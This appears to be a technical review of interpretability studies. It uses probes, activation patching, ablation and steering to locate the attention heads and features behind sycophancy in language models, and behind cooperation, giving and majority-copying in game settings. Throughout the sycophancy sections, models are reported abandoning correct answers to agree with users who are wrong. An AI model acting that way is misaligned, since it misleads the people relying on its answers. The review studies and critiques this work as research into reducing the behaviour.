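The result for Llama is fairly strong. The percentages fit a test set of 164 questions, in which the model gave up 44 of 85 correct answers without steering and 21 of 84 with it. However, steering the same heads in random directions accounts for 9 points of this 27-point drop. By the same calculation, Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it. This 6-point difference is smaller than its standard error, which is about 7 points if we treat the two runs as independent samples. The share of correct second answers is better evidence of an effect in Gemma, because it rose from 42.6 to 53.6 per cent.

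When the team applied the best steering settings to two other sets of questions, the sycophancy rate fell in all four comparisons, by between 0.9 and 7.6 points. Random directions changed it by at most 2 points either way. On one of these sets, though, instructing Llama to stay truthful worked about as well as steering.

In the residual stream, the probe was almost perfect, but steering along its direction left Gemma's sycophancy rate unchanged.

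Nonlinear probes found a strong signal in more heads, but steering with them lowered Gemma's second-answer accuracy from 36.0 to 32.9 per cent on a different split of the questions, while steering with linear probes raised it to 45.7. Genadi and colleagues suspect that some of the additional heads only correlate with sycophancy. But they took the steering direction from the weights of the probe's final layer. Those weights apply to the probe's hidden units and don't define a direction in the head's activation space, so the steering could have failed even if the probe had chosen the right heads.

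### What the unselected heads show

The random-direction control keeps the heads fixed and changes the direction, so it supports the claim that the probe's directions matter within the selected heads, especially in Llama. Testing the choice of heads would require steering an equal number of heads with low probe accuracy along their own probe directions. If that reduced sycophancy just as much, probe accuracy would be a poor guide to where to intervene.

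Genadi and colleagues compared the 32 heads in Gemma-3 with the highest probe accuracy to the 32 with the lowest, looking only at their attention patterns. While the model gives its second answer, the high-accuracy heads attend mostly to the user's doubt and the model's apologetic reply. The low-accuracy heads spread their attention more evenly over the dialogue.

This fits the idea that the selected heads pass on the user's doubt, but an attention pattern only shows where a head gets its information, and the head's output may still make no difference. Jain and colleagues found that when Gemma-2-9B played a sycophantic persona, one head in layer 26 shifted its attention more than any other they examined, but removing it barely changed the model's output.

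Sycophantic replies often begin by conceding that the user was right to object. If the probe's activations come from the reply itself, the probe may be recognising this wording rather than the decision that preceded it. The steered answers offer some evidence against this explanation. In one example, Gemma still apologises profusely but then repeats its correct answer about dinosaurs, so steering did not work just by suppressing the apology.

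### How many important heads a shortlist misses

Shortlisting saves a lot of computation in large models. Pandey estimates that patching every head separately would take more than 50 GPU-hours for a model with 32 billion parameters or more. The study therefore ranks heads by

$$w = \lVert \bar{o}^{\,\text{wrong}} - \bar{o}^{\,\text{right}} \rVert$$

where the two terms are the head's average outputs when the user is wrong and when the user is right. This isn't a trained probe, but it also measures only what differs in the activations, not whether the model uses the difference.

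In three models small enough to patch every head, this measure correlated with the effect of patching at between 0.41 and 0.61. These results give the ranking moderate support, since the measure accounts for 17 to 37 per cent of the variance in the patching effects. Pandey considers them a validation of the ranking.

To see what this could mean for a shortlist, suppose both measures follow a normal distribution across 1,024 heads, and a researcher is looking for the ten heads with the largest patching effects. The expected number of these ten on the shortlist is:

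| Length of shortlist | Correlation 0.41 | Correlation 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 102 heads (10%) | 4 | 7 |
| 256 heads (25%) | 7 | 9 |
| 512 heads (50%) | 9 | 10 |

Real scores are less regular than this, so the numbers are only a guide. Still, a researcher who tests a tenth of the heads could miss about half of the most important ones without knowing it, because they would never be tested. Patching a random sample of the low-ranked heads would give an estimate of how many the shortlist has missed.

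Averaging can make an important head rank low. Suppose a head's output points to whichever answer the user names, such as Sydney on one question and hydrogen on another. Over 200 questions these differences largely cancel, so the head's average output is nearly the same whether the user is right or wrong. A linear probe for "the user is wrong" could fail for the same reason. Patching works on one question at a time, so it can still reveal the head.

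The choice of measure also affects the support for Pandey's main claim, that the same heads serve sycophancy and the evaluation of false statements. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tasks share 21 of their top 32 heads when heads are ranked by average output, but only 3 of their top 15 when ranked by patching. That is still more than the 0.2 expected by chance. In the two smaller models, the tasks share 10 and 11 of their top 15 heads under patching, so the claim has better causal support there.

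### Patching first, then probing

Llama-3.1-8B has only 1,024 attention heads, so Chen and colleagues tested each one with a breaking patch. They ran the model on the prompt with an opinion and replaced the head's output at the last position with its output from the prompt without an opinion.

Such patches reveal both heads that carry the opinion and heads that select answers in general. To tell them apart, the team built a third prompt that contains no opinion and swaps the letters of the correct answer and a wrong one. The model's answer still changes from D to B, but only because B now labels the correct option.

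When the team patched the whole residual stream layer by layer, the effect of the exchanged letters appeared abruptly at layer 17, while the effect of the user's opinion began to rise around layer 12. The opinion therefore reaches the last position several layers before the model retrieves its answer.

The same division appears among individual heads. After layer 16, heads with a large effect in one comparison also tended to have a large effect in the other (a correlation of 0.85). In the earlier layers, the correlation was only 0.26, and some heads, which Chen and colleagues call opinion heads, mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Patching the four opinion heads with the largest effects lowered the sycophancy rate from 100 to 13.5 per cent. The rate starts at 100 per cent because of how Chen and colleagues selected the questions, so any disturbance can only lower it. Patching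 random sets of four heads would show how much of the drop comes from disturbance alone.

Probes then helped identify what information each group of heads carries. A probe on the opinion heads could decode the answer the user had named, but not the correct answer. A probe on the later heads could decode the correct answer when the user gave no opinion, and the user's answer when they gave one. The team compared each probe with one trained on shuffled labels.

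The prompts without an opinion distinguish the later heads from the opinion heads, because on those prompts only the later heads carry the model's answer. The prompts with an opinion could not have done this on their own, because on every selected question the user's answer is also the model's.

In another intervention, Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and inserted it into an unrelated one. Outputs from the later heads made the first question's wrong answer considerably more likely, while outputs from the opinion heads had about a fifth of that effect. They conclude that an opinion head mostly carries a reference, something like "the option the user named", and that later heads look up that option in the prompt. A probe trained on a fixed set of answers can't distinguish such a reference from the answer itself.

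They also tested whether the heads respond to the opinion or to its wording. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same in each of three variations, where the questions had no answer options, the user gave the opinion in a second turn, or the user described the answer without using any of its words (for example, by calling hydrogen the lightest element). The heads are therefore unlikely to be simply copying a word.

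### Ranking by patching and ranking by ablation

Patching and ablation can rank the same heads differently. If a head's output is $c$ without an opinion and $c + o$ with one, then $o$ is what the opinion adds, and $c$ serves whatever the head does in both situations. Patching replaces $c + o$ with $c$, which removes only the opinion signal. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, which also removes the head's other work.

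Take two invented heads:

| Head | Correct despite the opinion, after patching | Correct despite the opinion, after zero ablation | Correct with no opinion, after zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 98% |

Patching ranks head A first because A carries more of the opinion signal. But A also helps the model answer questions in general, so ablating it does more harm than ablating B. Chen and colleagues ranked heads for ablation by the sum of the two accuracies, which puts B (128) ahead of A (110).

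In Llama, ablating one opinion head at a time raised accuracy on questions with a misleading opinion from zero to as much as 44 per cent. Accuracy on questions without an opinion fell by at most 6 per cent. Ablating a few heads together removed most of the sycophancy with little loss of accuracy.

The patching ranking is better for explaining how the opinion affects the answer, and the ablation ranking is better for finding heads that can be switched off without damaging the model. Chen and colleagues ablated only heads that patching had already selected, so their ablation ranking could not include any head that patching had missed. Patching one head at a time to break the behaviour can miss any head whose role another head can fill.

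### When patching works and mean ablation does not

Pandey reports three models in which mean ablation of the shared heads had no clear effect on the sycophancy rate, while patching the same heads significantly changed the model's score for siding with the user relative to its score for contradicting them:

| Model | Sycophancy rate before | Change after mean ablation | Change in score after patching |
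|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39% | +3.5 points | −0.74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.5% | +3 points | +3.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 0 points | −0.31 |

The different measures may explain part of the contrast. A rate changes only when an answer flips, whereas a score can also reflect smaller shifts. The interventions also differ in strength. If a head's signal is 1 when the user is wrong and −1 when the user is right, patching changes it by 2 and mean ablation by 1.

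Pandey explains each case separately. For Llama-3.1-70B, Pandey suggests that other heads may perform the same function as the 57 ablated heads, which are only 1.1 per cent of the total. This is plausible, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect runs from −10 to +17 points, so a sizeable effect is also possible.

Llama-3.3-70B's rate of 3.5 per cent left little room for a fall but plenty for a rise, so the low rate does not fully explain the lack of change. Removing a sycophancy direction from the residual stream raised it by 27 points. The argument for Qwen3-8B has a similar gap. Its rate of 100 per cent could not rise, but it could fall, and setting the same heads to zero lowered it by 61 points.

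Patching the shared heads restored about 13 per cent of the difference between the two situations in each of the 70-billion-parameter models, while patching random heads restored less than 1 per cent. This is a partial effect, although Pandey calls the heads causally sufficient on the basis of it. Mean ablation gave −5.2 per cent in Llama-3.1 and −20.1 per cent in Llama-3.3, where a positive number would have indicated necessity. Simple redundancy would give a value near zero, so it doesn't explain the Llama-3.3 result. Other heads may have overcompensated, or the average output may itself have pushed the model the other way.

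### A head found only by ablation

Jain and colleagues examined 96 heads in six layers of Gemma-2-9B, about a seventh of the model's heads. They measured the effect of an ablation by the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the reply's first word before and after. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical. It is above zero whenever these predictions change, whether or not the change makes the model more sycophantic.

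One head, L30H7 (head 7 in layer 30), stood out under ablation but not on any of six descriptive measures, such as how focused its attention is or how large its output is. Such measures can therefore miss a head that an intervention finds. The result doesn't show whether a probe would also have missed L30H7, because the team trained its probes on the residual stream and not on individual heads.

The evidence that L30H7 is specific to sycophancy is mixed. Jain and colleagues divide the effect of zero ablation by the effect of mean ablation, and for this head the ratio was between 13 and 23. A high ratio suggests that the head's average output is a good substitute for its actual output, since mean ablation does far less damage than zero ablation. Jain and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as a sign that the head carries information that its average output can't replace. Better evidence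 of specificity is that ablating L30H7 disturbed the replies of the warm persona 2.34 times as much as those of the other two sycophantic personas.

The team's probes on the residual stream also show that information can be decoded from a layer even when removing it there has little effect on the output. A linear probe identified the persona with perfect accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but removing 32 directions that distinguish the personas at layer 18 had almost no effect on the next word. The same intervention at layer 22 had up to 80 times as much effect, though this was still only 6 per cent of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The team removed these directions only at the last position in the prompt, so later heads could read the persona again from the instruction, which would explain why the removal at layer 18 did so little.

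### Do the backup heads replace one another?

Jain and colleagues also ablated heads in pairs and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. For the warm persona, they reported:

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio | Interpretation in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H10 and L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | redundant |
| L22H3 and L18H5 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | redundant |
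| L22H9 and L22H3 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | cooperating |

They describe L22H10, L22H11 and L18H5 as backup heads that can substitute for one another. If so, ablating two of them together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. But ablating L22H11 alone had an effect of 0.011, and ablating L22H10 as well reduced this to 0.004. More likely, the two heads partly counteract each other, so removing L22H10 offsets some of the effect of removing L22H11.

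The KL divergence also makes joint effects harder to interpret because it grows roughly with the square of a small change. Suppose two heads each shift the model's word scores by the same amount in the same direction, and ablating either one alone has an effect of 1. Ablating both doubles the shift and gives an effect of about 4, twice the sum of the separate effects, even though neither head responds to the loss of the other. A ratio of 1.74 therefore doesn't show cooperation. If the two shifts are opposite, they cancel and the joint effect is close to 0.

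Recording one head's output while ablating the other would directly test whether the first substitutes for the second. A signed measure, such as the score for siding with the user minus the score for contradicting them, would also show whether two heads push in the same direction.

### Training can change the behaviour and leave the information

A probe's accuracy can barely change while sycophancy almost disappears. Pandey trained Mistral-7B on pairs of answers in which the preferred one contradicted a user who was wrong, and the model's sycophancy rate fell from 28 to 2 per cent. Before and after this training, Pandey fitted a probe to tell wrong opinions from right ones and tested it on false and true statements. The probability that the probe ranked a random false statement above a random true one was 0.844 before training and 0.836 after.

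Chen and colleagues found that ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can also strengthen existing heads. They compared Llama-3.1-8B before and after post-training. Seven of the ten most important opinion heads were the same in both versions, but the assistant's top ten had an average patching effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads before post-training. The heads that retrieve the answer had nearly identical effects in both versions.

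### Where the studies conflict

Removing the selected heads reduced sycophancy in one study and increased it in another. Chen and colleagues found that ablating the opinion heads made Llama less sycophantic. When Pandey set the shared heads of Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's sycophancy rate rose from 28 to 81 per cent, while its accuracy in judging factual statements stayed at about 70 per cent.

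The difference between the matched pairs can explain this. Adding an opinion to a prompt reveals heads that carry the opinion, whereas changing a right opinion to a wrong one reveals heads that respond to the error. Without those heads, the model is less likely to contradict the user. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that Pandey's heads reflect truthfulness. However, setting the shared heads to zero in Qwen3-8B reduced sycophancy by 61 points, so they don't have the same role in every model. The accompanying check on factual accuracy is uninformative for Qwen3-8B, because its accuracy was 50 per cent both before and after the heads were set to zero, which is what guessing would give.

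Pandey's averages don't settle whether a model represents the user's error when it gives in, because they include prompts on which the model did not give in. For Gemma-2-2B those were the majority, and the signal could come mostly from them. Qwen3-8B is a better test, because it agreed with every wrong opinion in the evaluation. In this model, a probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones ranked a false statement above a true one 85 per cent of the time. Some information about the error was therefore probably present when the model gave in, though a probe can't show whether the model used it.

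The studies also report different degrees of overlap between sycophancy and truthfulness. Genadi and colleagues found an average cosine of −0.22 between the direction for giving in and a direction for truthful answers. Pandey found average cosines between 0.43 and 0.81 between the direction for a wrong opinion and the direction for a false statement. The signs are compatible, because a direction that points slightly away from truth points slightly towards falsehood. The sizes may differ because Genadi and colleagues label what the model does, while Pandey labels what the user has said. Pandey attributes the smaller overlap to differences in prompt format. No model appears in both comparisons, so differences between models could also contribute.

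Different forms of pressure may involve different heads. When Chen and colleagues replaced the user's stated answer with an expression of doubt like the one Genadi and colleagues used, only four of the ten most important early heads stayed the same. The correlation between the heads' effects in the two settings was 0.27. A probe could decode the model's original correct answer from several of the heads that mattered only under doubt, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Patching shows that the heads help to change the answer, but a better test of suppression would be to check whether their output directly lowers the correct answer's score.

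The number of heads involved seems to depend on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few opinion heads account for most of the effect, but in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B the signal is spread over more heads. Jain and colleagues used very different prompts and measures, but their ablations also suggest a distributed mechanism in Gemma-2-9B. The ten most influential heads together accounted for at most 4.4 per cent of the effect of removing a whole layer's output.

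A researcher could test the conflicting accounts of what the heads do in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which both Pandey and Chen et al. studied. They could patch every head twice on the same questions, once between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with no opinion, and once between prompts with a wrong opinion and prompts with a right one. If the two comparisons selected different heads, the choice of matched pairs would explain the conflict. Training a probe on each head with both labels would also show how many causally important heads a probe-based shortlist would have missed.

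## Probes and interventions on cooperation, giving and copying

In some language models, a few attention heads carry most of the influence of a user's stated opinion. Cooperation and copying can depend on more than one piece of information, such as a partner's moves over many rounds or the views of a whole group, so more components may be responsible for them.

### Following a choice through the layers

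The probe that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos trained easily decoded the opponent's past moves, but it could not show how the model makes its own choice. They used the logit lens to follow that choice through the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer, which gives the probabilities the model would assign to the next word if it skipped the remaining layers.

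On prompts in which both players had always defected, the lens gave "Defect" the higher probability after each of layers 0 to 23. The probability of "Cooperate" then rose to reach 0.952 after layer 30, but the last layer reduced it to 0.393.

Skipping the last layer amounts to zero-ablating it, so the layer as a whole has a large effect on the choice. But it contains 32 attention heads and thousands of neurons, and the lens doesn't show which of them matter.

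To test smaller components, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos ranked the attention heads by how much they attend to the opponent's past moves, then set the outputs of the top five to zero, individually and together. Ablating any one head changed the final probability of cooperating by no more than 0.072. Ablating all five changed it by only 0.041, which suggests that some of them raise the probability and others lower it. They conclude that the tendency to cooperate is distributed over many heads.

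### What a positive control adds

When ablating a few heads changes almost nothing, the cause may be spread thinly over many components, or the ablation may not be working. In an earlier version of the same paper, the ablation code relied on an intermediate result that the program wasn't computing, so it never changed anything, and the seven published values were copies of the unmodified output.

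A positive control is an intervention that should have a visible effect if the method works. In the new version, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the same code to ablate all 32 heads of layer 10, and the probability of cooperating changed by 0.220. The experiment would therefore have detected an effect of that size from any of the five selected heads, so broken code does not explain the small effects.

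The control covers only the heads that were ablated. The five make up about 0.5 per cent of the model's heads, and the ranking favoured heads that attend to the opponent's moves. A head that mainly attends to the description of the game could matter more. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos acknowledge that their result bounds the influence of only the heads they tested. A distributed mechanism is a plausible explanation, but a few untested heads or the layers of neurons could also account for the behaviour.

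### One direction, and three random ones

The same study found a direction in layer 22 that controls the choice. If $v$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, clamping sets the activations' component along it to a chosen value $c$ and leaves the rest unchanged:

$$\tilde{h} = h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$$

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos clamped only the last position in the prompt. As they increased $c$ from −30 to 30 over twenty values, the probability of cooperating rose steadily from 0.000 to 0.925, and the model still produced fluent text.

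They had obtained $v$ by subtracting average activations in two contrasting sets of prompts. Repeating this on three new samples gave directions that were almost identical to one another but nearly at right angles to the original. They also tried three random directions:

| Clamped direction | Probability of cooperating at $c = -30$ | At $c = 30$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.000 | 0.925 |
| From new samples (range of three) | 0.020–0.048 | 0.081–0.506 |
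| Random, first | 0.786 | 0.111 |
| Random, second | 0.039 | 0.064 |
| Random, third | 0.858 | 0.038 |

The paper calls the effects of the random directions erratic because their signs are inconsistent, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. Reversing the third one gives an equally random direction that takes the probability from 0.038 to 0.858, nearly as wide a range as the original direction's. A clamp this strong can apparently change the choice along many directions. The steady rise over twenty values is better evidence that the original direction is special, but a fair comparison would require testing many random directions at the same twenty values.

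### How much depends on two words

The behaviour also depends heavily on the action labels. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had four models play 50 rounds against copies of themselves, and changed the description of the game step by step. Player A cooperated in the following share of rounds:

| Description of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named as the Prisoner's Dilemma | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
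| Neutral name, same action words | 51% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Payoffs also rescaled | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 72% | 52% | 36% | 47% |

The three larger models almost always cooperated when the actions were called "Cooperate" and "Defect", but did so much less when the actions had neutral names. In Llama-3-8B, the late rise in the logit lens also disappeared with the neutral names. A component found with the original names may therefore respond to words about cooperation and play no part in the same choice when the actions have other names.

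The lens is a poor guide to how the models play. Llama-3-8B cooperated far more when the game's name was removed, but its lens readings hardly changed. Part of the reason may be that the lens prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning and lacked the chat format used in the games. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also report that three models rank in the same order by final lens reading as by their play with step-by-step reasoning, but this is a mistake. Llama-3-70B had the highest reading, 0.821, and a distance of 0.00 from equilibrium, which they treat as full cooperation. By their own definition, a distance of 0 means constant defection, and full cooperation has a distance of 2.

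Other models can cooperate without these words. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on the Prisoner's Dilemma with randomised abstract labels. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, so the dependence on vocabulary in four older open-weight models does not hold for all language models.

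### Selecting features for giving

The Dictator Game is simpler because only one player makes a choice, dividing a sum of money with an anonymous recipient who has to accept the result. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct $100 to divide. The model gave away 49.1 per cent on average when the prompt called it "generous", 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it "selfish", and 46.4 per cent when the prompt used neither word.

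To find components behind this difference, they used sparse autoencoders, the method with which Tiwari and colleagues broke a truth probe into features. For each feature $i$, they calculated how well its direction $d_i$ lines up with the difference between the activations $h$ on the two prompts:

$$A_i = (h_{\text{generous}} - h_{\text{selfish}}) \cdot d_i$$

They repeated this with eight variations of the prompts, using other sums of money or words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept a feature only if it ranked among the top 1,000 active features of its layer every time, with the same sign. From these, they took the 2,048 with the largest average scores, or 0.024 per cent of all features.

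This percentage makes the set look smaller than it is. The dictionaries contain about 8.4 million features, and only a small fraction are active on any one prompt. The selected set averages 64 features per layer across 32 layers. Doubling the size of the dictionaries would halve the percentage without making the mechanism simpler.

### From association to patching

The scores $A_i$ measure association, so Zhang and colleagues then patched the features. They first sorted the features by the kinds of questions that activate them. One group contained features relatively more active on reasoning problems, and another contained features relatively more active on questions about sentiment, stereotypes and misconceptions. Patching these two groups, 655 features in all, had nearly the same effect as patching the full set of 2,048, while patching the remaining 1,393 had little effect.

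Under the generous prompt, inserting the features' values from the selfish prompt lowered giving as follows. The last column divides each drop by the 27-point difference between the prompts:

| Features patched | Drop in giving | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 328 more active on reasoning problems | 10.3 points | 38% |
| 327 more active on the other questions | 1.0 points | 4% |
| Random unclassified features, matched in number | 0.6 points | 2% |

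All of these features had passed the same selection by association, but patching showed that most of them had little effect. The random control has a weakness, however. Zhang and colleagues left a feature unclassified if it was rarely active on the test questions or about equally active on both kinds. Rarely active features may also change less between the generous and selfish prompts, so patching them would do little. A better control would use random features that change as much between the prompts as the selected ones.

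### Does the steering change generosity or numbers?

To influence giving without a persona in the prompt, Zhang and colleagues multiplied each of the 655 features' directions by the difference in that feature's activation between the two personas, then summed the results into a single vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations moved the model towards an equal split, and subtracting it moved the model towards giving nothing.

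The same vector also changed the model's behaviour in other games. In the Trust Game, an investor sends money that triples on the way to a partner, who may return some of it. The model invested 16.4 per cent of its money without steering, 43.2 per cent with the vector added and 2.8 per cent with it subtracted. Steering had effects in the same directions on contributions in the Public Goods Game, where several players pay into a shared account, and on offers in the Ultimatum Game, where the recipient can reject a proposed split and leave both players with nothing.

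One result suggests that the vector doesn't simply represent altruism. When the model played the recipient in the Ultimatum Game, adding the vector raised the smallest offer it would accept, but a more generous recipient should, if anything, accept less. Zhang and colleagues describe the shift as fairness-oriented, which is consistent with the result. The vector could also have made answers near half of the total more likely, and some of the features promote words such as "split", "50" and "zero".

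Zhang and colleagues used three short puzzles to check whether the vector affects numbers in general, and the answers barely changed. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so the model may favour a particular number too strongly for the vector to change it. A task that asks for an amount without involving another person would be a better test. They steered the model on two such tasks, dividing $100 between a safe and a risky asset and between today and next year, but treated them as further applications rather than controls.

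### Copying a wrong majority

Patching has narrowed the cause of copying to a few layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct 400 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly on its own. When three other models all argued for the same wrong answer, Llama switched to a wrong answer on 76 per cent of the questions. From layer 18 onwards, patching in the residual stream from a run without the other models restored 96 per cent of the probability that the correct answer had lost.

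Patching the whole residual stream is expected to give a high value in late layers, so the useful finding is that the damage builds up between layers 14 and 18. In this range, patching the attention outputs had an effect, but patching the outputs of the neuron layers had almost none. The cause is therefore fairly concentrated in these five layers, though they still contain 160 heads.

### An agent as a component

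In a group of agents, a component can be a whole agent. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) had language models identify a hidden national flag. Each agent saw only a crop covering a sixteenth of the flag. In one version, one agent at a time sent another its guess with a short reason, and each agent remembered the last eight messages it had received.

To find out when an agent copies others, Pavlova and Tanaka kept its crop of a flag fixed and varied how many of the eight messages in its memory named a wrong country, from none to all. When the crop matched only the correct flag, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 kept to the correct answer, but Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned it more often as the number of wrong messages rose. When the crop matched several flags, GPT-5.4 often named a third country whose flag also matched, instead of copying the messages. Testing only whether the GPT models resist wrong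 messages would not reveal this difference.

They then tested whether one could predict which agent matters most. In a game with eight agents and the German flag, they planned to replace one agent's crop with a highly informative one. Agent $i$'s score multiplies how much the new crop improves its accuracy when it answers alone, $\Delta p_i$, by how quickly its information can reach the others:

$$S_i = \Delta p_i \cdot \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{N}{\tau_{ij}}$$

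Here $N$ is the number of agents and $\tau_{ij}$ is the number of messages sent in the group before information from agent $i$ can reach agent $j$. With eight agents, a peer reached after four messages adds 2 to the sum, and one reached after sixteen adds 0.5. The formula uses only the order in which agents talk, so it can't predict whether an agent will believe the information it receives.

Two agents already had informative crops and scored zero. With the original crops, two of the eight agents ended the game with the correct answer. Patching each of the other six agents in turn gave these results:

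| Agent patched | Score | Additional correct agents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A4 | 1.81 | 6 |
| A7 | 1.19 | 5 |
| A2 | 1.01 | 1 |
| A6 | 0.64 | 1 |
| A0 | 0.47 | 4 |
| A3 | 0.46 | 1 |

The score correctly ranked A4 first: its new crop led the entire group to the right answer. The score was less reliable at lower ranks. A2 ranked third, but patching it added only one correct agent, which may have been A2 itself, while A0 ranked fifth and added four. The rank correlation across the six agents is 0.70. Pavlova and Tanaka ran only one game per patch, so chance could explain some of these differences. Averaged over ten runs with eight agents, the patch improved accuracy by 40 points, much less than the 75 points in the selected game.

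### Larger groups

The benefit shrank as the group grew, even though Pavlova and Tanaka always patched an eighth of the agents. With 128 agents, accuracy improved by only about 17 points. The patched agents can account for at most 12.5 points of any improvement. If they account for that much, the other agents' contribution to the improvement fell from 27.5 points to about 4.5.

Their mathematical model offers an explanation. In it, some agents have crops that clearly indicate the right country, others have crops that clearly indicate a wrong one, and the rest copy what they hear. If $a$ is the probability that a crop indicates a wrong country, a group of $N$ agents has no such crop with probability $(1-a)^N$. With $a = 0.16$, which is close to the value in one of their simulations, this is 25 per cent for eight agents and almost zero for 64. A single well-informed agent can eventually convince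 a small group in which nobody has misleading evidence. A large group nearly always includes some agents with misleading evidence, and they keep spreading the wrong answer.

Some large groups may still have influential agents. In the experiment, agents exchanged messages in random pairs. Pavlova and Tanaka expect interventions on individual agents to be more informative when agents communicate through a central message board.

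### When no small set is responsible

A search should allow for the possibility that no small set of components is responsible for the behaviour. A method that always returns the ten highest-ranked neurons doesn't, because some neurons will rank highest even if none matters much.

Suppose 100 of the imitation agent's 512 neurons each contribute 0.006 to the rate of following, for a total of 0.60. If a single measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the error is larger than one neuron's effect, and measuring that effect with a standard error of 0.003 takes about 45 repetitions. Correctly identifying ten of these neurons would account for only a tenth of the behaviour.

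If ablating single neurons has almost no effect, there are several possible reasons. A positive control and ablations of larger and larger sets can help to distinguish them:

| Explanation | Positive control | Ablating larger and larger sets |
|---|---|---|
| The intervention does not work | no effect | no effect at any size |
| A few neurons can replace one another | effect | sudden drop in following once the set includes all of them |
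| Many neurons each contribute a little | effect | gradual drop in following |
| The cause lies outside the tested neurons | effect | no effect, even with all of them |

The positive control should also show that the test can detect small effects. In a fixed-history test, a researcher could patch the agent's entire belief at one in ten recorded moments. The average effect should then be about a tenth of the effect of patching at every moment. An analysis that misses this smaller effect would also miss a neuron with an effect of that size.

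Before starting, the researcher can decide what counts as a small set, for example at most 20 neurons that together account for 80 per cent of the effect in new situations. In the example with 100 equal contributors, reaching 80 per cent takes 80 neurons. The researcher should then report that no set of 20 meets the criterion, and show how the effect grows with the size of the set.

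## What a learned gate is and what its activity can tell

Some networks have gates, units that scale another signal up or down. If an agent had a gate on the information it gets from an expert, a researcher could record the gate's activity during ordinary play and perhaps see when the agent relies on the expert. That would take far less work than intervening on hundreds of neurons. But researchers use the word "gate" for different things, and a match with the results of a causal search would mean something different for each:

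| | When training sets it | Role in the behaviour | What a match with a causal search would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in gate | with the rest of the network | scales a signal inside the network | activity recorded without intervening predicts the results of interventions |
| Fitted gate | afterwards, on the frozen network | none in normal runs | two kinds of intervention give similar results |
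| Attention map inside a probe | afterwards, on saved activations | none | the components that carry the information also affect the behaviour |

The attention map that picked out the imitation agent's social neurons is of the last kind, since it only weights neurons for a classifier.

### Gates that belong to the network

Suppose an agent combines a social signal $s$, such as the direction in which the expert is heading, with its own estimate $p$ of where to go. A built-in gate $g$ between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

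$$y = g\,s + (1-g)\,p, \qquad g = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The network computes $g$ at every time step from its current input $x$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ along with the network's other parameters.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design for a recurrent memory, uses the same formula. There, $p$ is the stored value and $s$ a new candidate value, so the gate determines how much of the memory the network overwrites. Another common design, long short-term memory (LSTM), has three gates for each memory cell:

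$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t)$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content $c_{t-1}$ stays, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much the rest of the network receives. With three gates per cell, an LSTM with 512 cells has 1,536 gates.

A small difference in a forget gate's value can greatly change how much a cell retains over many steps. If nothing new enters the cell and the gate stays at 0.999, about 41 per cent of the content is left after 900 steps, compared with only 0.01 per cent at 0.99. An agent might remember a route with the first value and lose it with the second, though the two would look almost the same on a plot of the gate's activity.

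Some designers put gates directly on social information. In *MGpi* (2019), a model of how agents behave in groups, a gate weights the signals from each neighbour before they reach the policy. The gate computes this weight from the neighbour's relative position and orientation, so a high value can't show that the neighbour's message was relevant. In *Social Hippocampus Memory Learning* (2026), agents share a collective memory, and a gate scales each dimension of that memory before it is added to the agent's own. Opening this gate brings in more of the collective memory without reducing the agent's own.

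Language models can have built-in gates too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes one that multiplies each attention head's output by a gate computed from the input at the current position. A gate of 0.25 has the same effect as sending three quarters of the head's attention to an empty position. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, in a similar design, the gate only controls how strongly the head contributes. The size of that contribution also depends on the head's output. A gate of 0.9 on an output of length 0.1 lets through 0.09, while a gate of 0.3 on an output of length 10 lets through 3.

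### When an open gate changes nothing

The formula for the mixture can also be written as

$$y = p + g\,(s - p)$$

The gate's effect therefore depends on how far the social signal differs from the agent's own estimate. Take directions in degrees:

| Situation | $g$ | $s$ | $p$ | $y$ | Effect of the gate, $y - p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert heads where the agent would go anyway | 0.9 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
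| Expert heads elsewhere, gate nearly closed | 0.2 | 90 | 30 | 42 | 12 |
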